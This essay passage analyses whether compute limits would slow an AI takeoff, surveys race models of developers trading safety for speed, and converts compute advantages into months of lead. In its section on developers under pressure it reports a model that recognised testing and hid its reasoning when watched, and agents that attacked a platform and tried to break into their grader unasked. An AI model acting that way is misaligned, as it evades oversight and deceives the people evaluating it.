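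Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. Their estimate of 2.58 falls to 0.89 when they price compute differently, and at that value the ceiling would apply again.

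Past inventions also provide evidence about whether research needs huge experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 innovations behind the openly available models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the operations used in each original paper. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations (FLOP) on a single machine with eight chips. GPT-4's training run took about 500,000 times as many. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they only rearranged existing calculations to run more efficiently, though some of these still needed many chips for testing.

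Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. The same was true under a cap on total operations set at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His count leaves out failed experiments, later and larger runs that test whether an idea still works at scale, and closed laboratories' unpublished work. It also includes only the first phase of training. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research. But researchers under a cap would economise, and a study of past research cannot measure that effect.

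Some ideas may take little compute to invent but need a large fleet of chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, a laboratory with clever automated researchers but no new chips would accumulate ideas it could not fully use. But laboratories may have found such algorithms because their compute kept growing. With a fixed fleet, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

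### The case that compute will not bind soon

Davidson expects that r is between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, so compute would become a serious constraint only late in a takeoff. In his Forethought note, he points out that the estimates from other industries come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also count only the number of workers, while automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.

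Davidson's most important argument is that better software eases the compute shortage that is supposed to slow its progress. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can run twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips. Sceptics answer that only experiments close to the size of the leading models count, and that better algorithms don't add to their number. Davidson replies that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, because training runs have grown much faster than the stock of AI chips.

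This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. A milder bottleneck is still possible, because laboratories were also hiring quickly in those years, and the extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments.

Davidson's argument is weaker when he rejects the lower values of r because the ceilings they imply seem implausibly low to him. He also claims that it makes little difference early in a takeoff whether r is −0.2 or 0, but with a thousand times today's labour, the formula gives a 10-fold speed-up if r is −0.2 and a 32-fold speed-up if r is 0.

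His overall estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on uncertain inputs, and some other models do not address whether scarce compute would slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour in research but leaves out experimental compute, so a takeoff that its equations allow could still stall for lack of chips.

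### How strong the loop is today

AI systems can already do some of the labour of research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. It is harder to tell whether each gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce an even faster gain.

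To judge whether scarce compute would slow AI that improves itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort rises with more capable AI, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of people and chips stays fixed. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless someone keeps adding people or chips.

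They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research effort at 1. Past models suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. Progress therefore sustains itself if

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

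where x is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the index. The threshold is about 15 per cent per point.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point.

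The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The estimate of 9 per cent implies that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger, while the lower survey figures imply roughly 3.5 to 7 times. Much of the difference between the estimates could therefore come from how much one trusts programmers' reports of their own productivity.

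Adding automated researchers may also help less than adding people. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that spending more on inference for research soon brings little return, at least with current models.

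In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, in which its own models rate how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Both findings can be true because a laboratory can automate a quarter of its work and still have to wait for the rest.

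METR came closer to finding a doubling two months later, after spending 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), one of Anthropic's own model reports had estimated 1.7 times, and METR added newer models that the public has not seen. Those models explain part of the difference from earlier figures.

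METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This does not settle the dispute about bottlenecks, because Anthropic's stock of chips was still growing and its researchers also had more compute for experiments. Nobody has yet observed what automated research achieves with a fixed stock of chips. Employees using the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

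Infobae also reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

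### Doubts that a takeoff is coming

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu don't find an intelligence explosion plausible and expect transformative AI in 2045 or later. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast interview, they stress that besides research, AI needs more hardware, complementary inventions and a wider economy that can use it. On this view, even perfectly automating AI research would leave most of the work undone.

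Naam's doubts rest on diminishing returns and on data from OpenAI suggesting that AI can automate only short stretches of research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Naam also argued in September that progress had not accelerated. METR's findings weaken that point, at least for Anthropic. But acceleration alone doesn't prove that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which came from a new way of training.

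Others have shifted towards expecting rapid progress. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from failing at sums to solving famous problems in about three years. However, progress in mathematics may have been easier because proofs, unlike AI research, need no experiments on chips.

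### What each answer means for limits on chips

If compute is the bottleneck, a limit on chips slows a takeoff even after AI has automated research. The limit would have to cover the compute used for experiments, where the bottleneck lies, as well as the final training run. It would also have to apply to all of a laboratory's chips, because a rule that only blocked very large runs would still allow thousands of smaller ones.

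If scarce compute wouldn't slow self-improving AI, the leading laboratories may already own or rent enough chips for a takeoff, and cutting off new supplies would then be too late. Limits would have to take effect before AI can automate research, for example through waiting periods for new models. Restricting experiments tightly enough to stop most new ideas would be much harder. Even a limit of eight H100s would have allowed half of them, according to Barnett's figures.

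Limits could also cover inference, because automated researchers need chips to run on even if their ideas need few experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of automated researchers a laboratory can run equals its inference compute times the efficiency of its algorithms, divided by the compute each researcher needs. If efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could run three times as many researchers each year. To hold the number steady, a regulator would have to cut the permitted inference compute by two thirds every year. The regulator would also need a way to distinguish inference used for research from inference that serves customers.

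If Davidson's range for r is right, when the limits take effect matters more than whether they exist. At r = −0.2, a laboratory that increased its research labour a thousandfold would make progress ten times as fast with the chips it already has. A cap on new chips would start to slow progress only after that.

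## How competition wears down safety: the race model

In a race, a careful developer can lose to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this problem, and later researchers have extended the model. It shows when concentrated computing power would make a race safer and when more dangerous.

### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability x, which stands for everything that helps it get there, such as researchers, algorithms and computing power. Capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is

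score = x − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe. At e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

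The parameter µ determines how much capability matters compared with caution. At µ = 1, a team that abandons all precautions gains as much as the full difference in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At µ = 10, it gains only a tenth of that difference, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They consider three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

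### How the risk depends on what teams know

**No information.** Suppose that all the teams choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning, and that one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e to the team if the AI is safe, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

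s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en. If µ is at least en, all teams choose complete safety and the risk is 0.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose s = 0.5, and the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 0.5. However, neither team can raise its own payoff by being more careful alone.

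**Private information.** If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team realises that it will probably lose unless it cuts corners, so weaker teams choose less safety. The most capable team still wins. A team with capability x is the most capable with probability (x/µ)^(n − 1), and weighing a small cut in safety as before gives

s × e × (n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x

where s′ is how much safety rises with each unit of capability. The solution is a straight line, s = x/k, with k = en − e + 1. (If s = x/k, then s′ = 1/k and the left side becomes x × e(n − 1)/(k − 1), which equals x when k − 1 = e(n − 1).)

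The winner's capability is the highest of n random draws, which averages nµ/(n + 1). As long as µ is below k, the risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)k)

If µ is k or more, every team with a capability above k is completely safe. Only weaker winners are dangerous, and the risk is

k^n/((n + 1)µ^n)

**Public information.** If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is Δ, the leader's lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

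s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. The lead averages µ/(n + 1), so if µ is below e the risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

If µ is e or more, the risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n)

The last term corrects for leads larger than e, since a leader cannot be more than completely safe. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

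| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they help identify what makes a race more dangerous. More enmity never lowers the risk, and a larger µ never raises it. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. With private information, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to cut corners.

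### A lead divided by enmity

With public information, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1 and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. It can be completely safe if enmity is 0.3 or less.

Concentrated computing power can mean fewer racers but a larger prize. In the model, the average lead rises from a sixth of µ with five teams to a third with two, but a larger prize makes losing worse and so raises enmity. These effects can cancel out. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with five teams and 42 per cent with two. If enmity doubles to 1 as the number of teams falls from five to two, the chance is still 67 per cent.

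Enmity in this sense depends on how much losing the race would harm a state, as well as on how much it dislikes its rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that a state is unlikely to take great risks to build the next fighter jet first, even against a bitter rival, because losing would do it little harm. A government that expects superintelligence to give its owner an unmatched advantage has a high e even towards a country it doesn't hate.

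Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in the inequality above only the follower's matters. The leader has to cut corners because the team behind it wants so badly to avoid losing. An export control that deprives a rival of chips may widen the lead but also convince the rival that losing would be intolerable. If the lead and the rival's enmity both double, the leader has to cut just as many corners as before.

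The 2013 model also treats capability as a matter of luck, whereas developers can buy some of it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), players buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Expensive compute makes the outcome safer if performance grows faster with compute than safety does, and more dangerous if safety grows faster. Giving only one player very cheap compute can bring the chance of a safe outcome close to 100 per cent, but a smaller discount can lower safety. A government that subsidised a national champion might therefore increase the danger if the subsidy were too small. The model keeps the number of players fixed, though in reality a large enough subsidy could drive the others out.

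### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Teams would be safer if they knew less, because a team can only cut corners selectively if it knows when doing so would help it. A team that knows nothing has the same chance of winning as every other team, and it has to weigh the extra danger of cutting corners against that average chance.

With private information, a weak team knows it needs to take risks. This causes a disaster only if the weak team wins, which requires all the others to be weak too, and for large µ the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^n. With public information, the danger comes from a close contest between the top two teams. The chance of such a contest shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ, which is why public information is much riskier than private information when µ is 4. When µ and enmity are both low, public information can be safer, because a leader that can see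 its lead doesn't need to guard against a close rival that may not exist.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. That view is hard to defend now that many tests compare the leading models and outsiders estimate how many chips each laboratory uses.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the comparison between private and public information also depends on luck. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. They consider two states and let the one with the lower score win sometimes. If d is a state's lead in score, its chance of winning is

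1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning at m = 5, 73 per cent at m = 10 and over 99 per cent at m = 50. In their simulation, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6. Above that, it is more dangerous.

A race may become more decisive as the research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would require, and they were working in secret. Scaling laws may be moving AI in the same direction, although GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5 suggests that luck and new ideas still matter.

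Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. Their example of a dangerous race between states that could not see each other's capabilities is the Cold War missile build-up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union had only four by 1961. The United States had built 40 by then and more than 1,000 by 1965. Their example of a close, public race is the space race after Sputnik. They contrast these with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which set off no race, and with the many states that accept they are far behind in nuclear weapons and have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One case of each kind can't test the theory. The missile case also fits loosely, because much of the build-up produced more of an existing weapon.

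### The conflict with agreements to slow down

If information about capabilities is dangerous, developers should keep their capabilities secret. But an agreement to slow down requires each side to see what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy by modeling a race that continues over time. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability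 and fall at a rate β with its rival's.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing whatever the other did.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.
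- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a hazard of 0.9. If the leader slows down for a while against a rival that never does, it earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it races, so it races, although both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety.

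Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. Suppose a firm sees its rival's models only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can gain by cheating before its rival responds. When the hazard lies between the two boundaries and never exceeds the upper one, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough.

The two results concern different uses of information, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable they are, then choose once and cannot respond to each other's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can watch the other's conduct and race if the other cheats. An agreement might therefore be designed to reveal whether a developer is keeping to the agreed pace but as little as possible about how good its models are, though separating the two would be difficult.

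Their optimistic cases depend on both firms knowing how large the hazard is. As the first section described, AI researchers disagree about whether a dangerous takeoff is possible. A developer that thinks the hazard is low will race even if its rival is willing to slow down.

Sharing knowledge could also be part of the bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

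### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a larger lead can make a race more dangerous if the laggard still has a chance of winning. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a larger lead is always safer when capabilities are public. In the 2022 model, two states gain knowledge over time, and in each period they can deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to win by deploying early. But a hostile and fairly capable laggard will deploy the technology before it knows how to do so safely. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with less risk, so the race becomes safer.

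The difference comes from how a race ends. In the 2013 model, a team too far behind loses even if it abandons every precaution, whereas in the later model, a trailing team that deploys early may still succeed, however far ahead its rival is. For compute policy, taking some of a rival's chips could therefore be worse than taking none, if it leaves the rival desperate but still able to act.

Stafford and colleagues also find that small improvements in safety can make disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, a laggard waits if deploying its most powerful technology carries a disaster risk of about 17 to 20 per cent. If research reduces the risk to just below 17 per cent, the laggard deploys the technology, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Larger improvements avoid this problem. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may already be willing to deploy their most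 dangerous technology.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race with several dangerous steps, in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then faces danger from its rival's tests as well as its own, so its own caution protects it less, and both states invest less in safety. This fits AI better than the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since several laboratories already train and deploy powerful models.

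### How many laboratories, and how large a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) replaces the single winner with a contest in which arriving early improves a laboratory's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, but customers can still switch to a later model, as Anthropic's changing fortunes suggest they do.

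In Gan's baseline case, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. If the prize depended half as much on arriving early, the chance with three laboratories would fall to 49 per cent.

To explain the speed of the race, Gan calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a laboratory accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). With N laboratories, the required fall in H is

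N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly rate at which a laboratory discounts later rewards (0.25 per cent), κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves its odds (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of all that the laboratories have at stake (one half). With three laboratories, the first part is 0.0075 and the second is 0.075, for a total of about 0.083. Someone deciding for all three would accept the month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. A laboratory demands a much larger reduction because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates and hopes to take the prize from the others.

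Gan's percentages depend heavily on his starting assumptions, so the comparisons between cases are more useful than the percentages themselves. He takes the 75 per cent for three laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and chooses κ so that laboratories spend half their compute on capability research. If a full-speed takeoff took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would produce that split.

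Each laboratory in his model also keeps its own compute when another joins, so the model doesn't show what happens when more developers share a fixed supply of chips. According to Gan, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues covers that case, and there too more competitors shift resources from safety to speed.

### Does racing always pay?

All these models assume that safety puts a developer at some disadvantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier. That is plausible for months of testing before a release, but less obvious for work that makes models reliable, since a laboratory that cannot trust its automated researchers has to spend time checking what they do. If some safety work saves at least as much time as it takes, the race threatens only the other precautions, though these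 may include the ones that matter most for preventing a loss of control.

Requiring more safety work may not solve the problem, because developers can respond by going faster. Gan considers a rule that raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of every laboratory's compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the laboratories also put more compute into capability research, which cancels part of the benefit.

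*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing is in a country's interest. Supporters of racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that these supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The second point is strongest in the cases where Fudenberg and Koh find two equilibria, because a country's best choice then depends on what it expects its rival to do.

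The size of the prize matters for states too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model. The paper argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. States that believe the winner will take everything are the least likely to agree to one.

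### What developers have done under pressure

The models describe incentives, but evidence of how people respond to them is harder to find. The Manhattan Project is a common example. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to allow time for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained when they went ahead with the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb helps explain the haste, but not all of it, because the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost.

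*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the incentives on pairs of volunteers, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind explained unsafe development better than their general willingness to take risks. This supports the idea that developers who fall behind take more risks with safety, though volunteers in a game have far less to lose than a company or a government.

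The clearest evidence from AI laboratories is in OpenAI's own rules. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in 2025 the company changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The 2013 model predicts this kind of response, in which one team's lower safety leads another to lower its own. The clause permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards but doesn't show that the company has done so.

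OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is more ambiguous. According to Rodriguez, the model could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Competition may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI may also have judged the remaining risk acceptable. The company had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security, so competition had not prevented every delay.

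Rodriguez expects the pressure to grow as AI takes over more of the research. A month's pause now puts a developer about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all AI research, the same pause could put the developer behind by several months of progress.

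## What a lead in compute buys in time for safety

A developer far enough ahead of its rivals can pause development and still be ahead when it resumes. It can use the time to test its newest model, fix the faults it finds and protect its systems against theft. According to this argument, a large advantage in compute makes AI safer if a careful developer has it. This works only if the lead lasts longer than the safety work and the developer is willing to pause.

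In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could learn little from them about such dangers. Researchers can learn more from today's models. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading them, though nobody had asked them to do either. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making a model's aims match what people intend.

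### From a compute ratio to months

Suppose that the leader has R times the effective compute of its closest rival, and that the rival's effective compute grows by a factor g every year. The rival reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = R. Solving for t and converting to months gives

lead in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g

Effective compute grows through more chips and better algorithms, so its yearly growth factor, g, is the product of the two rates. A reasonable round figure for g is 15, with a factor of 5 from chips and 3 from algorithms. The 5 is slightly high, since Heim and colleagues report a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The 3 comes from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of how fast algorithms for predicting text improve.

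| Leader's advantage in compute | Slower chip growth (g = 7.5) | Central case (g = 15) | Progress twice as fast (g = 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.1 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 5-fold | 9.6 months | 7.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 10-fold | 13.7 months | 10.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 14-fold | 15.7 months | 11.7 months | 5.8 months |

The time gained grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, so each additional month requires a larger increase in compute than the last. Every doubling of the advantage adds about three months in the central case, whether the leader goes from 2-fold to 4-fold or from 50-fold to 100-fold.

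If progress doubles in speed, the 15-fold growth that used to take a year takes six months, and the lead in time halves. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed suggests this may already be happening. However, the length of the lead depends on the rival's speed, so a leader whose AI accelerates its research will extend its lead until the rival has similar help.

Slower growth in chips has the opposite effect. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If developers' compute grew at that rate, a 10-fold advantage would be worth nearly 14 months.

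The formula gives short leads among American laboratories. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute, which translates to a lead of seven weeks, and 2.8 times SpaceXAI's, which translates to less than five months. These figures fit Amodei's remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the formula doesn't reliably predict which company is ahead. Anthropic was third in compute, yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes it as currently winning the race.

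A pause uses up the lead in capability month by month, but the leader keeps its chips. When the rival draws level, a leader that has kept buying chips still has R times as much compute as the rival and can pull ahead again. But it cannot keep the rival from reaching the same capability. If that capability is dangerous, the pause helps only if the leader has found a remedy by then and the rival adopts it.

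### The formula tested on the United States and China

Comparing American and Chinese companies is a better test, because their compute differs far more than that of any two American laboratories. At the end of 2025 the five largest American owners held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, about 14 times the share of Chinese companies, which held just over 5 per cent. A gap that large should put Chinese developers about 12 months behind.

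They seem to be closer than that. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to 10 months.

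Ownership figures understate the compute Chinese developers can use, because they also rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total is made up of about 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 1,026,000 rented in foreign data centres. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from what Chinese models need for training and serving users, and got nearly the same number.

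The predicted lead shrinks as the count becomes more complete. The middle row of this table uses customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from these records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

| Basis of comparison | American advantage | Predicted lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that each country's companies own | 14-fold | 12 months |
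| Chips located in each country | 7-fold | 9 months |
| Chips of the five American owners against all those China can use | 5-fold | 7 months |

ChinaTalk's range would put the last figure at five to nine months. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would matter less for a run entirely inside one foreign data centre.

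The smuggled share is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts with chips reported in indictments and the press as having left legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, on the assumption that roughly a quarter of cases come to light, raises the figure to 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

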